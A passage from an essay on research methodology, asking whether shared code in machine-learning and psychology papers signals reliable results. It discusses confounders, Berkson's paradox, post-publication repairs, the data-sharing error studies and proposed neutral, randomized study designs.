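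Researchers can adjust for a confounder statistically only if they can measure it. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 519 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and could work out how much computation training took for only 109 models. Adjusting for a cruder measure, such as whether any author works at a company, would leave part of the confounding in place.

### Subfield, cost and age

Code sharing varies widely even within one discipline. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found that 17.1% of papers on fabrication shared code, compared with 47.9% on rendering and 57.9% on images. If margins are also larger in research on images, pooled data will show a link between code and margins even if there is none within any subfield. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the journal, the topic and the region where the first author works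 helped predict whether a paper had code. Papers based on data-driven methods were the most likely to have it.

The size of an experiment can create a negative link between measured code quality and results. Large models usually score higher than small ones, but a tester with one graphics processor can't run them. If a study marks their code as not runnable, high scores will be associated with low code ratings even if the code is flawless. The same happens if testers give up after a fixed number of hours and larger experiments take longer to set up.

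A paper's age affects both its code and its scores. In Besiroglu and colleagues' sample, the odds that a paper from 2021 had code were about eight times those for the earliest year. Older code is also more likely to break, because its dependencies have changed. Since scores on a benchmark tend to rise over the years, recent papers will often have both higher scores and code that works. Their margins over earlier methods may be smaller, though, because a new method can't gain five points when the best one already gets 98% of the questions right.

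*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it examined, and that the decline began in 2023 at two of them. Comparing papers from the same year is therefore safer than assuming that code sharing rises steadily and fitting a straight line through all years.

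### Repairs after publication

A strong result can also lead to better code. More people try to use the code, report what doesn't work and sometimes send in corrections, and the authors have a reason to respond.

In a hypothetical sample of 200 papers, 100 have strong results and 100 have weak ones, and half the code in each group works on the day of publication. Over the next two years, users and authors repair 30 of the 50 broken repositories in the strong group but only five of the 50 in the weak group. A researcher who then tests the code will find that it works for 80 of the strong papers and 55 of the weak ones. This difference in code quality is real, but it arose after publication, so it can't have helped to produce the results.

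The effect could be considerable, because papers with code attract much more attention. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* found that they have more than twice as many citations on average as papers without code, though it describes this only as a correlation. Fan and colleagues' study of GitHub stars has the same problem with timing. This problem is fairly easy to solve, because Git, the system most authors use to record changes, usually lets a researcher retrieve a repository as it stood on a given date.

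### One test run that measures two things

Some links come from how reproducibility is measured. Suppose researchers test 100 repositories. 60 run, and 40 of those produce the published number, while the other 40 repositories crash. The success rate is 67% for code that runs and 0% for code that crashes, but the 0% is true by definition because crashed code can't produce a number. It doesn't mean that the papers with broken code reported wrong results.

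The tester's own mistakes can also affect both measures. If ten good repositories crash because the test machine has the wrong graphics driver, the study will record all ten as both bad code and failed reruns.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring the two things separately. One person could score the documentation and dependency files without running the code, and another could fix any crashes and then compare the output with the paper. If repaired code matches the published numbers as often as code that ran at once, crashes can't be used to judge the numbers.

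### Which papers get into the sample

A selection effect is a pattern that comes from how papers are chosen for a sample, not from the papers themselves. Suppose a conference receives 400 papers. Half have strong results and half have good code, and the two are unrelated, so there are 100 papers with each combination. The conference accepts every paper that has strong results, good code or both.

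| | Strong results | Weak results | Share with strong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good code, accepted | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Poor code, accepted | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Code quality and results are uncorrelated among all submissions, but their correlation among accepted papers is −0.5. This is because the conference rejected the 100 papers with both poor code and weak results, so any accepted paper with poor code must have strong results. This is Berkson's paradox, which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarises as selection into a sample creating spurious associations.

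The same selection can make good code look like a sign that reported scores are accurate. A paper with poor code needs a high reported score to be accepted, and that score can come from true performance, bias or luck, while a paper with good code can be accepted with a lower score. Accepted papers with poor code will therefore tend to have more inflated scores, even if bias and luck were equally common in both groups at submission.

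Real conferences are less consistent, which weakens the effect. If the conference in the example also accepted 20 of the 100 papers with neither merit, the correlation would shrink to −0.33. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that another accepted, according to figures quoted in *Decision System Engineering*, which is about as inconsistent as in the 2014 experiment. Code also seems to have little effect on acceptance. At the language conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, papers with code were accepted only slightly more often than those without.

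Selection is probably stronger in reproduction challenges, because few participants pick a paper with neither a striking result nor code that looks easy to run. Samples of highly cited papers and popular repositories may have the same problem.

### Do authors withhold what they doubt?

Authors know things about their results that readers don't. They may have seen the method fail with other seeds, or know that the best score depends on a trick. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* gives an example from its authors' experience with image segmentation, in which a model labels every part of a picture. Some researchers raise their score on a benchmark with hidden answers by combining several models, or by averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of each test image. They barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the released code. They showcase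 the plain version of the method on a dataset with public answers, and that version is fully reproducible.

If authors hold back code when they doubt a result, releasing it suggests that they trust the result, even though the code itself doesn't improve it. But authors may also release code because they are proud of a high score, whether they earned it or got lucky. Either motive would link code release to higher scores, but only the first would make the scores of papers with code more trustworthy.

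The closest test comes from psychology and concerns data instead of code. In 2005, Wicherts and other researchers requested the data behind 141 recent papers. They received none for 73% of the papers, although everyone they asked had signed a statement agreeing to provide it. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, went back to 49 of these papers, from two journals. Data had been shared for 21 of them but not for the other 28.

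Wicherts and colleagues couldn't check data that authors withheld, so they looked for errors visible in the papers. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, and anyone can recalculate the p-value from the other two. Among 1,148 results that the papers presented as significant, 49 had p-values that didn't match the recalculated ones. Of those 49, 47 were too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

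The papers without shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 errors. In a regression that adjusted for the number of results per paper, sharing was associated with 56% fewer errors. Seven papers reported at least one significant result that was no longer significant after recalculation, and none of the seven had shared data. If sharing were unrelated to such errors, the chance of all seven being among the 28 papers without shared data would be about 1.4%. Those 28 papers also had weaker evidence, with significant p-values averaging 0.0124, compared with 0.0079 in the other papers, so more of them were close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

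Fear of exposure would explain these results, but Wicherts and colleagues also suggest a confounder that could explain them without anyone hiding errors. Careful researchers may make fewer mistakes and also keep their data in better order, which makes it easy to share.

Larger studies have not confirmed the link with errors. *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, 2017), co-authored by Wicherts, reports three of them, which used statcheck, a program that automatically finds and recalculates p-values. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the original design and used papers whose authors had been asked for data.

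| Study | Papers | Form of sharing | Errors in papers with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicherts and colleagues | 49 | On request | 56% fewer (p = 0.028) |
| Nuijten and colleagues, two journals on decision making | 498 | Published with the paper | 10.7% of results, against 8.8% without shared data (not significant) |
| Nuijten and colleagues, PLOS journals and *Frontiers in Psychology* | 4,017 | Published with the paper | 13.7%, against 12.9% (not significant) |
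| Nuijten and colleagues, *Psychological Science* | 426 | Open Data badge | 12.0%, against 9.6% (no consistent difference) |
| Claesen and colleagues | 286 | On request | 17% fewer (p = 0.43) |

In a statistical model of *Psychological Science* articles, those with the badge had fewer errors in 2014 but not in the following two years. The 95% interval in Claesen and colleagues' study runs from 47% fewer errors to 31% more, which is consistent with a moderate link but excludes the original estimate. There was no clear difference in errors that changed whether a result was significant, which appeared in 7 of the 108 papers with shared data (6%) and 14 of the 178 without (8%).

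Claesen and colleagues also obtained the 2011 data, repeated the analysis and got the same numbers. The original result is therefore reproducible, but it depends heavily on how one looks for errors. When they replaced the hand-checked findings with statcheck's for the same 49 papers, the papers with shared data had slightly more errors than the rest. Statcheck missed 436 of the 1,148 results. For the results that both methods found, the error classifications differed in only seven papers, mostly because statcheck didn't account for legitimate corrections and one-sided tests. The hand check is probably more accurate, but the finding is fragile because a few papers can reverse it.

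Neither replication retested the other 2011 finding, that evidence is weaker when authors don't share. Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023), in *Care to share?*, suggest that this link may arise because the typical strength of evidence and habits of sharing could both differ between the fields and topics researchers choose. The psychology studies give little reason to assume that authors who withhold material have made more mistakes. They don't settle the question for machine learning, because a wrong p-value is not much like data leakage or a neglected baseline.

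### Studies that could separate the explanations

A better study would measure how much each paper overstates its result, R − T, instead of the reported score R. To estimate T, someone with no favourite among the methods has to retest them. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* calls for studies like this, whose main subject is the comparison and whose authors are reasonably neutral. For example, a team could take 60 methods published on one benchmark, give each the same tuning budget and many seeds, and subtract the new scores from the published ones. If good code is a sign of reliable numbers, the gaps should be smaller for papers with good code. Because all the methods share a benchmark, differences in subject or difficulty can't explain the result.

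Even neutral researchers can mislead themselves. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) warns that researchers who switch from the performance measures they originally selected are likely to get results closer to what they hoped for. The team should therefore commit to its datasets, measures and analysis in advance. An easier way to estimate T is to use the score that a method gets as a baseline in later papers, but this score is often too low because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline well.

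Comparing papers from the same research group removes most differences in money and fame. In the example with 200 papers, a comparison within groups would correctly find no effect. But a group that released code with one paper and not with another may have done so because it trusted the result it released code for more.

Changes in policy get around this problem if authors have no choice about whether to comply. Researchers compare the change at a journal with a new policy to the change at a similar journal without one:

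effect = (after − before at the journal with the policy) − (after − before at the other journal)

Nuijten and colleagues twice compared journals that introduced a data-sharing policy with journals that did not. After the PLOS journals began to require data in 2014, the average share of inconsistent results in their psychology papers rose from 12.5% to 13.5%, while at *Frontiers in Psychology* it rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. The estimated effect of the policy is therefore a reduction of 2.1 percentage points, and the interaction was significant in their statistical model. In the other comparison, one of two journals on decision making began to encourage sharing, and the estimated effect was an increase of 3.4 points, which was not significant. Each estimate assumes that both sides would otherwise have changed in the same way, but with only one journal or publisher on each side, any other change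 at either could explain the difference.

Policies may improve reproducibility more than they reduce errors. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which data-sharing policies improved reproducibility only a little, but reproducibility was much higher when authors also shared code. Machine-learning conferences could run a cleaner test by requiring code in some randomly chosen research areas a year before the others. Authors could still avoid the rule by submitting elsewhere, so organisers would have to watch for a drop in submissions.

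When papers are chosen for audit at random, their popularity doesn't affect which ones get checked. Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg examined more than 1,000 articles based on the same European survey in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*. About 35% of authors shared code, and the researchers randomly sampled 100 of the articles with code. Of 699 results in the sample, 51% were numerically reproducible, 26% came out differently and 23% could not be obtained. The differences were usually minor and didn't lean in one direction, which suggests that bias was not their main cause.

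But a random sample of authors who shared code doesn't represent those who didn't. A conference could avoid this problem by announcing before the deadline that it will audit a random tenth of the accepted papers and that their authors must supply everything the audit needs. The audit would need about 90 papers with good code and 90 with poor code to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. Rerunning all 180 in full would cost about $1.6 million at SAI's median estimate of $8,900 each, so organisers would probably have to repeat only the final scoring or choose papers that are cheaper to rerun.

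Randomly varying access to the code would show how much it helps people reproduce a result. Researchers could take 100 papers with released code, assign two teams to each and randomly choose which one gets the code. Both teams work on the same paper, so its age, authors, subfield and computing requirements can't explain a difference in success. RECLAIM, by contrast, compares different papers, and AutoExperiment removes only a few functions from each program. A third team could receive a tidied version of the code that behaves identically, which would separate the benefit of having code from the benefit of having good code. The teams without code would have to avoid the public repository, and any AI agents used might have seen it in training.

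This experiment would still measure only whether other people can obtain the published number, and any data leak in the code would remain. Testing whether writing good code makes authors' own results more accurate would require intervening before the results exist. A funder could offer a software engineer's help to a randomly chosen half of its research groups, then pay for a neutral retest of every group's methods.
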